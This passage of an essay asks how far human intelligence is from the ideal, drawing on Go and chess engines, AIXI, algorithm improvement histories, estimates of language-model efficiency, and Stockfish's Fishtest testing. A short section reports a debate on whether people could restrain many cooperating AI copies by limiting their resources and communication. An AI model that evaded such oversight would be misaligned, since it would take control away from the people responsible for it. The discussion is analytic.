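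Ratings count only wins, though, and a lead of half a point is enough to win at Go. Handicaps give a different impression of the gap. In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone handicap and still won. Two stones is a big handicap between professionals, but it doesn't suggest an enormous gap. So whether the best humans were far from best play in Go depends partly on whether the gap is measured in games won or in handicap stones.

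Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a later engine to grade more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after programs became stronger than people. This is evidence against the claim that humans had nearly exhausted Go. Thousands of professionals had studied the game full-time, with strong incentives to play well, and still had habits they could improve within a few years once a program showed them how.

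A program can play Go far better than people and still be far from perfect. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent eventually learned to let KataGo form a ring around a group of stones, and KataGo then failed to defend the ring. It won more than 97% of its games, and strong amateurs learned the strategy and used it themselves. Such an engine is therefore an imperfect measure of how far human play is from best play.

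Games also favor computers because computers can practice far more than people. During its first three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. A professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. The ideal is relative to data as well as computation, and after the same 110,000 games the human might well be the better player. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based entirely on how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks. By that standard, a high rating is little evidence of intelligence unless we know how much practice it took.

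### What would the ideal be outside games?

In a game, perfect play is easy to define even where nobody can compute it. For general intelligence the best-known candidate is AIXI, an imaginary agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, discards those that don't fit what it has seen so far, and gives each remaining program q a weight of 2 to the power −L(q), where L(q) is the length of the program in bits. A 10-bit explanation therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI then picks the action a with the highest value of

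Σ 2^(−L(q)) × R(q, a),

where the sum runs over the remaining programs and R(q, a) is the total reward it would collect after a if q were the real world. It plans its later actions in the same way.

AIXI can learn any regularity that a program can express, but no computer can run it. Discarding the programs that don't fit would require a way to tell which of them ever produce the next observation, and Turing's result about whether programs stop rules out a general method for that. Every possible machine therefore falls short of AIXI, including the best AGI that anyone could build, so it is a poor standard for judging whether people are close to the ideal.

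In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a more useful standard, *bounded optimality*. Of all the programs that can run on a given machine, the bounded-optimal one has the best expected results in a given environment. If a chess computer has one second per move, a program that searches for the perfect move is useless, because it will still be searching when the second is up. The bounded-optimal program makes whatever compromises work best in one second.

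By this standard people are a long way from the ideal at chess. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10 while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second. By almost any estimate a brain does far more computation than a 2009 phone. But evolution did not select brains for chess, and a player cannot use the parts that handle balance and vision to calculate variations. A brain could therefore use its computation poorly at chess and still be close to the best possible program for living a human life.

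Bounded optimality also shows that the first exception is weaker than it sounds, because the best possible program depends on the hardware. Even if the brain runs the best program possible for its size and speed, a machine with a thousand times the capacity could be far more intelligent. People could therefore fall hopelessly behind an AGI even if nobody could find a flaw worth fixing in the AGI's design.

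### The case that people are far from the ideal

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, Kaj Sotala, and Nick Bostrom all argued between 2012 and 2014 that machines could greatly exceed human intelligence. Much of their case is about physics. Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at around two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Signals in the brain travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, so they need over a millisecond to cross it. In that time light travels about 375 kilometres. The brain also has to run on about 20 watts and fit inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal.

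These are real limits that no designer would choose. The brain partly makes up for its slow neurons by using billions of them at once, which helps with seeing but not with problems where each step depends on the last. However, the figures describe only the brain's hardware, not how well the brain uses it.

Other parts of the case do concern the program. Yampolskiy, drawing on Sotala and on Muehlhauser and Salamon, lists advantages an AI might have. The list includes uninterrupted work, speed, copying and extra memory, which would help even an AI that thought exactly as people do. It also includes nearly optimal rationality, code that the AI can edit quickly, and a direct sense for source code, comparable to sight. Psychologists have found many systematic errors in human judgement, but some of them may be sensible shortcuts for a brain with little time, in which case removing them would do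 more harm than good.

Bostrom also argues that we should expect humans to be close to the *least* intelligent creatures that could have built a technological civilisation, because they were the first species on Earth to build one and did so very soon, in evolutionary terms, after becoming able to. I think this is convincing as a claim about evolution, which had no time to adapt people to physics or programming.

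It does not show how far the limit is above people, because the first species to cross a threshold would have barely crossed it even if the limit were only slightly higher.

### Doubts about how much room is left

*How Smart Are Humans?*, a LessWrong post, suggests that language may explain much of the gulf between humans and other animals, which people usually take as evidence that intelligence can vary enormously. If humans were only 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates but were the only ones with complex language, they could still pass on knowledge, build on it for generations, and eventually reach the Moon while chimpanzees did not. Language might also be a one-off gain, with nothing comparable still to come. The post presents this as speculation, and predicts that AI systems will end up considerably smarter than people in any case.

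One reader objected that humans are abysmal at AI research. A paper in *Nature* in 2000 described the advantages of the rectified linear unit, a simple component of neural networks that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The field ignored it for about a decade, rediscovered it around 2010, and was using it almost everywhere by 2015. The reader thought an AI could gain a lot just by trying forgotten ideas from old papers.

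The post's author asked what the reader was comparing this performance with. Researchers do badly compared with what is *information-theoretically* possible, meaning everything that follows from the data they already have. They may do much better compared with what is *computationally* possible, because drawing the right conclusion can take an impossible amount of work. For example, a table with 64 rows specifies a rule with six yes-or-no inputs, but there are 2⁶⁴ such rules, about 18 billion billion, and finding the shortest formula for one can still require a long search. Any reasoner with limited resources has to skim most of what it knows, so the author would expect even an AI at the limit of what is possible to miss things that look obvious in hindsight.

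This is a good reply to hindsight in general, but a weaker one to the reader's example. Even in 2000, testing a new component in a small network took few resources. The hard part was knowing which of thousands of neglected papers deserved a test, and a laboratory with many tireless workers could have tested a great many of them, which would have required more labour but not necessarily a better mind.

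In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asks whether a system with enough learning ability can improve itself without limit. He calls this level of ability universality. Chimpanzees are clearly below it. Individual people may be too, since their learning slows as they mature and every learner's built-in assumptions restrict what it can learn. But the scientific community replaces its assumptions from time to time, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. He concludes that universality exists and that a community of human-level minds has it, so machines would differ from people only quantitatively.

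Hall's historical evidence is suggestive at best, because a few centuries of progress cannot show that progress has no limit. Even if he is right, a universal learner can be extremely inefficient. A commenter in the discussion *Why do people think humans are stupid* accepts both points and suggests that humans may be the dumbest universal learners. Universality would matter more for the premise that people will eventually be unable to improve a smarter system. If people can in principle understand anything the AGI understands, they can in principle understand its design, though perhaps not soon enough to be useful.

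In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) looks for limits on self-improvement in the task of prediction. He considers an agent that starts with some probability for each hypothesis and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The agent could calculate the update more accurately until the result is exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting probabilities intelligently, since by definition they contain whatever it didn't learn from data. To get better data, it has to interact with the world. Benthall concludes that a system won't get very far by rewriting its own code, and that it would mainly need hardware and data.

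These limits exist, but Benthall does not estimate how far any actual system is from them. Exact updating over a rich set of hypotheses is too slow to be practical, so a real system has to approximate, and one approximation can be far better than another on the same machine. A system could also build a successor with different starting assumptions, based on everything it has learned. Yampolskiy correctly adds that gains can shrink without their total approaching a ceiling, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The series grows slowly, though, and takes 12,367 terms to reach 10.

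### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. One of his reasons is that general intelligence does not exist. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He also thinks that a mind depends on its body, upbringing and culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little. He notes that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world.

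Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He responds to the theorem by arguing that most possible problems have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with coin tosses. A rule that always predicts heads with probability 0.73 does well with only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts heads with probability (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, soon does well with any biased coin. A person does better still, because they will spot a repeating sequence of heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule settles on one third for heads. Solomonoff induction, the method of weighing programs that AIXI uses, is more general than any person, so general intelligence comes in degrees and people are not at the top.

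That answers the argument from the theorem, but ranking Solomonoff induction above people does not show how far above them it is. It is also uncomputable, so its ranking does not show that any machine could be far smarter than people. Yudkowsky's reply about high IQs is stronger. All humans have brains of nearly the same size and design, so the differences between them are little evidence of what other designs could do. The smartest chimpanzee has not built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no primate could.

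He also relies heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human Go in three days, and sees no strong reason why an AGI could not surpass human science in a similar way. One possible reason is that AlphaGo Zero could easily get perfect feedback. It could play millions of games inside a computer, and the rules determined who had won. Medicine has no equivalent, because doctors have to wait to see whether the patient recovers. Mathematics and programming are much closer to Go, because a computer can check much of the work.

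### Speed, copies and quality of thought

A machine could outperform people by thinking faster, by running as many copies, or by thinking better. Only the last requires the brain's program to be far from ideal. Hall calculates that a human-level AI running at a thousand times human speed, with no other improvement, could read a book in a second, complete a college course in ten minutes, and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

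Faster thinking can only partly make up for worse thinking. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy is not so sure, because nobody has given a dog thousands of years of lessons. Delays elsewhere also limit the gains from speed. Yudkowsky guesses that making AI researchers a thousand times faster might make their progress only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for their computers.

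Copies of an AI have a similar problem, at least if they cooperate as badly as people do. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who discussed and voted on their moves over the internet. MIRI observes in its reply that thousands of times as much brain did not make up for a modest difference in skill. The copies might cooperate much better than people, though. In the discussion of *How Smart Are Humans?*, one reader pointed out that training a student to the level of an outstanding expert takes years and often fails, while copying an AI passes on everything at once.

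The post's author agreed that such advantages would probably give unchecked AI systems most of the power on Earth, even if they thought no better than people. But the author believes the source of the advantage matters. If it comes from memory, data and processors, people can restrain the growth by controlling those resources, and can stop the copies from communicating freely. The reader replied that a group of AIs collectively much smarter than people is about as hard to oversee as a single brilliant AI.

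## Sorting, matrix multiplication and language models: how close first attempts came to the best

The first program people write for a task is sometimes close to the best possible. The second exception is the case where the first AGI is such a program, which the commenter on LessWrong thought would be a ridiculously lucky accident. The history of algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs carry out, gives some idea of how rare such accidents are, because researchers can compare the first method for a problem with later ones.

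### A survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, collected this history from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into families, and kept only the 113 families that a textbook author had thought important enough to discuss. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows with the input size, n, for example from n² to n log n. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

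Just under half of the families barely improved, even for very large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The median family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. The rate was higher for larger inputs because an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with input size saves more time on them.

The half that barely improved doesn't necessarily support the second exception. A family's first algorithm may have been optimal, but researchers may also have neglected the problem, or it may be so hard that every known method is impossibly slow. Sherry and Thompson count a change from one impossibly slow method to another as no improvement, so their unimproved half includes problems that people solved almost perfectly at once and problems that nobody can solve well today.

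In 19% of the families, the first algorithm already took n log n steps or fewer. Most problems require a program to read the whole input, which takes n steps, so for a million items an n log n method is at most about 20 times slower than the best possible one, ignoring constant factors. By that standard, roughly one first attempt in five was close to the best, which makes such a start uncommon but plausible. Another 31% of the families began with methods whose running time grows exponentially, and these often cannot handle even 100 items on a modern computer.

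A simple first attempt can be far slower than the best method, as happened with the problem of finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander proposed the problem in 1977, along with a method that tries every stretch and takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. He soon reduced this to n², and Michael Shamos reduced it to n log n. Jay Kadane then reduced it to n, in work that Sherry and Thompson date to 1982. His method goes through the list once, keeping a running total and starting again from zero whenever the total becomes negative. At a billion steps a second, a list of a million numbers would take Grenander's first method about 32 years and Kadane's a thousandth of a second. No method can have a lower growth rate than Kadane's, because a program has to read every number.

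All of these problems have exact answers, and Sherry and Thompson excluded methods that only approximate them. Much of what people use intelligence for, such as recognising a face or planning a career, falls outside the survey.

### Sorting a million items

An early method for sorting left little to gain. The obvious way to sort a list is to find the smallest item, move it to the front and repeat with the rest. That takes about n²/2 comparisons for n items, or 500 billion for a million items. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote a program for merge sort, before anyone had built a computer that could store it. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two items at the front. It needs at most 18,951,425 comparisons for a million items. At a billion comparisons a second, a computer would take more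 than eight minutes with the obvious method and about 19 milliseconds with merge sort.

A short proof shows that no method based on comparing pairs of items can do much better than merge sort. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases. A list of n different items can start out in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the method has to tell them all apart. It therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is 18,488,885 for a million items. Merge sort needs at most about 2.5% more.

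People kept inventing sorting methods anyway, and Sherry and Thompson count 18 in this family. Some use less memory or suit modern processors better. Others avoid the limit by not comparing items. Counting sort, for example, tallies how often each number occurs and writes the numbers out in order. If the numbers fall within a limited range, it takes about 4n steps, or four million for a million items. So merge sort was almost unbeatable at the problem as mathematicians had stated it, but programmers still gained something by noticing that many real lists are easier to sort than that problem assumes.

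### Multiplying large matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is most of the computation in running a neural network. The textbook method for two N × N matrices takes N³ multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it needs more additions. The four entries can themselves be matrices, so a program can apply the method to large blocks, then to the smaller blocks within them, and so on. The number of multiplications then grows as N to the power 2.81 instead of 3. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it falls from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

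Researchers have since lowered the exponent many times, to about 2.37, and in 2025 the AI system AlphaEvolve saved one more multiplication on 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. With an exponent of 2.37, and again leaving constant factors aside, the 1,024 × 1,024 product would take about 14 million multiplications. It needs at least about a million operations, since the answer has that many entries, but nobody knows how close an algorithm can get to that minimum. The textbook method seems to take about 80 times as many operations as the best known method, and may take as much as 1,000 times as many as the best possible one.

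Most software nevertheless still uses the textbook method or something very close to it. According to Sherry and Thompson, nobody seems to have implemented the algorithms that descend from a 1990 breakthrough by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, because their constant factors are enormous. (This is unusual. Where they could count the actual steps, which was in 65% of the families, better growth rates generally did not bring larger constants.)

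Engineers have gained far more by improving how the textbook method runs. The LessWrong post *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a quick test that multiplied two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. Three nested loops in Python took more than two minutes, while the standard library numpy took about 40 milliseconds, making it over 3,000 times faster. Numpy normally does the same billion multiplications, but in compiled code that keeps the numbers it needs close to the processor and handles several at once, so by Sherry and Thompson's measure there is no improvement. A first attempt can therefore use a reasonable algorithm and still waste more than 99.9% of the computer's time.

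### Problems that have no best program

Merge sort is close to a known limit, and matrix multiplication presumably has a limit that nobody has found. But in 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no best program. Weisstein writes in *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem* that for one yes-or-no problem, any program that takes time T can be replaced by one that takes time proportional to the natural logarithm of T. If the first program took 10¹⁰⁰ steps on some very large input, the logarithm would be about 230. A third program can beat the second in the same way, and so on forever.

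Blum constructed such a problem by going through a list of all possible programs and choosing the answers so that every program that runs too fast gets at least one wrong. A program that solves the problem has to reconstruct these choices, and the programs near the start of the list take by far the longest to deal with. A longer program can save time by storing the results for the first hundred, and a still longer one can store them for the first thousand. There is always a faster program, but no general procedure can work out what it has to store. Van Emde Boas covers this "non-effectiveness" of speed-up in *Ten Years of Speedup*.

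The theorem rules out near-optimal software for such a problem only as inputs grow without limit, so it helps the commenter less than it seems to. Only finitely many programs fit into a given computer's memory, so one of them must be the best for inputs up to a given size, and bounded optimality, the standard from the discussion of chess, still makes sense. If no procedure can find the speed-ups in general, neither people nor machines can count on finding them, so an AGI would have no special advantage.

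Blum's theorem also appears to contradict Marcus Hutter's result from Omohundro's talk, that a general program comes within a factor of five of the fastest one on large enough inputs. Hutter avoids the contradiction by comparing his program only with programs that can be proved correct and whose running time can be bounded.

Hutter's program starts with the method supplied with the problem, however slow. It spends a tenth of its time searching all possible proofs for one that shows another program solves the same problem within a stated time. It spends another tenth calculating which of the programs found so far would be fastest on the present input, and the remaining 80% running that program. Finding a particular proof takes the same time whatever the input, so the search time hardly matters when the input is large enough.

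But the input would have to be absurdly large, because the number of possible proofs doubles with every additional bit of length. Reaching a proof 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters, takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) steps, and useful proofs about programs are usually much longer than that. Given a list to sort and the obvious slow method, Hutter's program would use the slow method, because it wouldn't find a proof about merge sort in time. An ordinary programmer could improve on the program in an afternoon, even though it is nearly optimal in theory.

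### How quickly language models become cheaper to match

Language models are more like AGI than sorting algorithms are. No one can calculate how good the best possible language model would be, but researchers can measure how much less *training compute*, the number of calculations used in training, later developers need to reach the same level of performance. If the first model to reach that level had used close to the least compute possible, later developers could not have saved much.

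Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of additional compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With their average value of k, 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

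exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak point is k, because estimating it requires models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The Llama 2 models imply a factor of about 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 models about 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they got a factor of 9.

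Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a more direct method. Scher, who works on MIRI's technical governance team, divided an index that averages ten tests into levels. For each level, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average of the lines. His best guess was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

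One of Scher's checks compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which would be about a fortyfold reduction over a year. But a single unusual model can badly distort a trend line for the compute needed to reach a given capability level. In early 2025 xAI's Grok 3 became the first model in the data to reach one of these levels, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with, by the available estimates, far less compute. The line for that level therefore falls by a factor of nearly 30,000 a year, even though nobody had invented a vastly better algorithm that week.

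One reader suspected that wasteful models such as Grok 3 explained the overall result. When Scher left out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader accepted this but pointed out that developers may increasingly train models to do well on the tests, and that newer models often do more computation when they answer, which training compute does not include. Both would make progress look faster than it is.

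The larger reason for the gap between 6 and 60 is that the two studies measure different things. Scher measures *catch-up*, the compute needed to match what somebody has already done, while Ho and colleagues try to measure progress at the frontier. Catching up is easier, partly because of *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's performance and took 3% of the compute to train. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate where they could identify them, whereas Scher kept them in. When Ho and colleagues tried Scher's method of drawing lines, they got a median of about 10, with results from 2 to 400, and considered the method unreliable.

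Allowing for all of this, Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with a range of 2 to 50. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quoted the published range of 3 to 60.

Frontier progress matters more than catch-up for the second exception. Distillation shows that a small model can come close to an existing large one, but not that the large one could have been better with the same compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, which is roughly half the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. So even the leading models of recent years were some way from the best that their compute allowed.

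### One big change and many small ones

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that new ideas came at a much less steady rate than these yearly factors can suggest. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known improvements of that period, and together these improvements made the models less than ten times more efficient.

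To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues compared two designs at different scales. The LSTM, an older kind of neural network, reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can process a whole passage at once, and nearly all current language models use some version of it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. By extending the trend to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023, the researchers could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the change to the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

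The extrapolation is bold, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ calculations and the estimate concerns models trained with about 10²³, as Epoch AI points out. If the estimate is right, the original Transformer was a remarkably good first attempt. Undoing the main design changes since 2017 made it less efficient by only a modest factor, which did not grow with scale. The Transformer is like merge sort in this respect, but nobody has proved that a much better design is impossible. Researchers working on LSTMs before 2017 also didn't know how much better a different design could be.

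The experiments also provide little evidence about training data, which Epoch AI suspects is behind most of the recent gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency rose tenfold each year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI doubts the differences in design could explain a gain that large, and thinks carefully filtered and machine-written training text may explain a good deal of it. An AGI could therefore have an excellent design and still be far from ideal because its developers trained it on the wrong data.

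### Forethought's estimate of the remaining distance

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed attempt to estimate how much room for improvement would be left. It estimates that training an AI system that can fully automate AI research could become between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching the limits of software, a factor of between a million and ten million billion. Effective compute, which combines hardware and software gains, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

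Forethought makes this estimate in two steps. It first assumes that a person's brain does about 10²⁴ calculations in a lifetime of learning, and that training the first such AI system will take about 10²⁸. That would make the system four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, which Forethought widens to a range of two to six. It then estimates how far human learning is from the limits by listing possible gains and guessing the size of each.

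| Source of improvement over human learning | Forethought's guess |
|---|---|
| More data than a lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
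| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low guesses gives about 7,000, and multiplying the high ones gives about 90 trillion, or roughly 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought considers the upper figure extremely high and suspects that it counts some gains twice, so it cuts the figure to 10 orders of magnitude, which is 10,000 times lower. It gives no calculation for this cut.

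The first row of the table shows how uncertain the inputs are. A rule of thumb for language models is to use about 20 pieces of training data for each adjustable number in the network. Forethought applies this rule to the brain, assuming about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons and one piece of data per second for 30 years, and concludes that people learn from far too little data. But the rule comes from experiments on language models, and one piece of data per second is an arbitrary way to count what a person sees and hears. Forethought itself says the brain might follow a completely different rule.

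Multiplying the guesses also assumes that the gains don't overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on real improvements to language models. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7 times, but making all the changes together gave 7.9 times. Forethought acknowledges another reason for doubt, which is that the largest past improvement in training efficiency it could find was about 100 times over three years, for matching GPT-2.

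The second exception holds only if nearly all of these guesses are much too high. Without the first row, the total would still be about 5 to 15 orders of magnitude. Even if the whole table were dropped, the gap between the AI system and human learning would still be a factor of 100 at the low end. But that gap depends on the assumed 10²⁸ calculations, and nobody knows how many the first such system will need. If it needed 10²⁵, it would be only ten times less efficient than a person, and the case against the second exception would depend almost entirely on the table.

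## Stockfish: people improving a program that none of them can beat

According to the argument from imperfect software, people can no longer usefully improve a system once it is far enough above them. Chess programs are a good test of this claim because the strongest ones overtook the best human players about two decades ago, and people have kept working on them. Volunteers write the leading program, Stockfish, which is free. When the Stockfish team released version 11 in January 2020, they estimated that on an ordinary four-core computer it could hold its own against the human champion with a thousandth of his thinking time, or about seven seconds to his two hours. It has become much stronger since.

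Stockfish's guide for new contributors, *Creating my first test*, lists a recent C++ compiler, the version-control program Git and an account on the website GitHub among the requirements, but not chess skill.

### How Fishtest judges a change

Contributors send their proposed changes to Fishtest, a network of computers that other volunteers lend to the project. Fishtest plays the changed program against the current one in pairs of games that start from the same opening, with the two versions swapping colours. In the first round, each side has ten seconds for the whole game, plus a tenth of a second per move. Changes that pass go to a second round at sixty seconds. The maintainers then review changes that pass both rounds, and can still refuse one that complicates the code too much for what it gains.

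Most useful changes are so small that they are hard to detect. A typical one might raise the program's score against its predecessor from 50% to 50.2%. That is two extra points in 1,000 games, while luck alone commonly moves the total by about eight. Even the best chess player couldn't see such a difference by watching the games.

Fishtest therefore uses a *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two hypotheses: that the change has no effect on Stockfish's strength, and that it brings a particular small gain. As results come in, Fishtest calculates how probable they would be under each hypothesis and divides the second probability by the first. The logarithm of this ratio, called the log-likelihood ratio, starts at zero, rises when the results favour the change and falls when they don't. The test stops when the logarithm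 reaches an upper or a lower limit.

The limits depend on how often the developers are willing to be wrong. Let α be the chance of accepting a worthless change and β the chance of rejecting one that really has the stated gain. The upper limit is ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower limit is ln(β/(1 − α)), the formulas in Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, a piece of chess-testing code. With both error rates at 5%, the upper limit is

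ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94,

and the lower limit is −2.94. The number 19 makes sense if we consider all the sequences of results that lead to acceptance. Each is about 19 times as probable for a good change as for a worthless one. A good change has a 95% chance of producing one of these sequences, so a worthless change has a chance of about 95/19 = 5%.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) records a change to Stockfish that contributor Ryan Hirsch proposed in February 2026. The change would make the program use null-move pruning more often when its position was improving. This shortcut skips a line of play if the program would still be doing well after giving up a turn. In the first round of testing, the new version won 23,291 games, lost 22,895 and drew 43,286. Out of 44,736 pairs of games, it was ahead in 11,088 and behind in 10,706.

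The log-likelihood ratio is approximately

N × d × (x − d/2) / s²,

where N is the number of pairs, x is how far the new version's average score per game exceeded one half, d is what x should be if the change has the stated gain, and s² is the variance of the average score within a pair. Here x was 0.002213 and s² was 0.03316. Fishtest states its hypotheses in "normalized" Elo points, which, as Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains, make the expected length of a test independent of how often games end in draws. The stated gain was two of these points, about one ordinary Elo point in this case, which makes d 0.001482. So the ratio was

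44,736 × 0.001482 × (0.002213 − 0.000741) / 0.03316 ≈ 2.94,

and the change passed. It went on to pass the second round after another 95,880 games.

A test with the number of games fixed in advance would have needed about 327,000 games to reach the same error rates. Fishtest's sequential test needs about 160,000 on average if the change is worth either nothing or exactly the stated gain. Hirsch's change took fewer because it gained about 1.5 ordinary Elo points, more than the hypothesis required. A change that makes the program three points weaker usually fails after about 25,000 games.

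These tests are practical because the games are short. One processor core plays four first-round games in about two minutes and four second-round games in about twelve, according to a rule of thumb in Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*. At that rate, both rounds of Hirsch's test would have taken about 230 days on a single core. But the Stockfish team reported in 2023 that Fishtest could use tens of thousands of cores, and 10,000 of them would finish in little more than half an hour.

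A worthless change can pass both rounds only by chance, and at most about one in 400 should do so. Contributors can therefore submit many bad ideas without doing much harm to the program.

### What the method has gained

The Stockfish team reports that version 14, released in July 2021, was at least 400 Elo points stronger than version 7, a top program in 2016. That is a gain of about 80 points a year for a program that was already stronger than every human player at the start.

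Later releases continued the trend at a slower pace. The team measured gains of 36 points for Stockfish 15, up to 50 for Stockfish 16, up to 46 for Stockfish 17, up to 46 for Stockfish 18 (released in January 2026), and up to 44 for Stockfish 19. Together these come to at most 222 points over version 14, which would give the newest version an expected score of about 78% against it. When the Stockfish team released version 17, it said that someone upgrading from version 14 could analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality.

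The developers measured these gains themselves, mostly by playing one version of Stockfish against another, and the results depend on the openings used. In the forum thread *Stockfish 15.1 is ready* (2022), a user quoted tests in which that version gained 17 points over version 15 from unbalanced openings, but only 7 from standard ones. Balanced openings between such strong programs mostly lead to draws, which hide differences in strength. However, an outside test found a total gain nearly as large as the developers did. Next Chess Move (2026) played a build from two weeks after the release of version 18 against version 15. In one batch of 500 games, the newer build was 125 points stronger, give or take 13, while the developers' figures add up to 142.

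The largest single jump came from a change in how Stockfish evaluates positions. A chess program searches possible sequences of moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Until August 2020, Stockfish made these estimates with a formula that experts had written by hand, based on chess concepts such as the safety of the king. A small neural network then took over most of the evaluation. Its designers had developed it for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and it is fast because a typical move requires redoing only part of the calculation. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* reports that the network gained 93 points in 60,000 short games and 89 points in 40,000 longer ones. It gained these points even though the new version examined only half as many positions per second, according to *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

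Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the release as a whole was about 130 points stronger than version 11, roughly a third of the gain between 2016 and 2021. Better networks also strengthened later releases. In February 2024 the Stockfish team removed the handwritten evaluation altogether, and that version was up to 27 points stronger than the one before.

This history partly supports the commenter. By then, Stockfish played better without people's knowledge of chess, and a machine supplied much of what replaced it. The newest networks learn from hundreds of billions of positions evaluated by another program, Leela Chess Zero. But Stockfish did not modify itself. People brought the network over from shogi, chose the training data, wrote the training software and redesigned the network several times. For version 18, contributors added inputs that show which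 pieces are under threat, an idea a chess beginner would understand.

### A test instead of superior insight

Stockfish's contributors don't need to know more about chess than the program does, because they can find out whether a change works without understanding why. They need to propose a useful change occasionally, and they need a test that uses little enough computing power to run on every proposal and is reliable enough to identify the ones that work.

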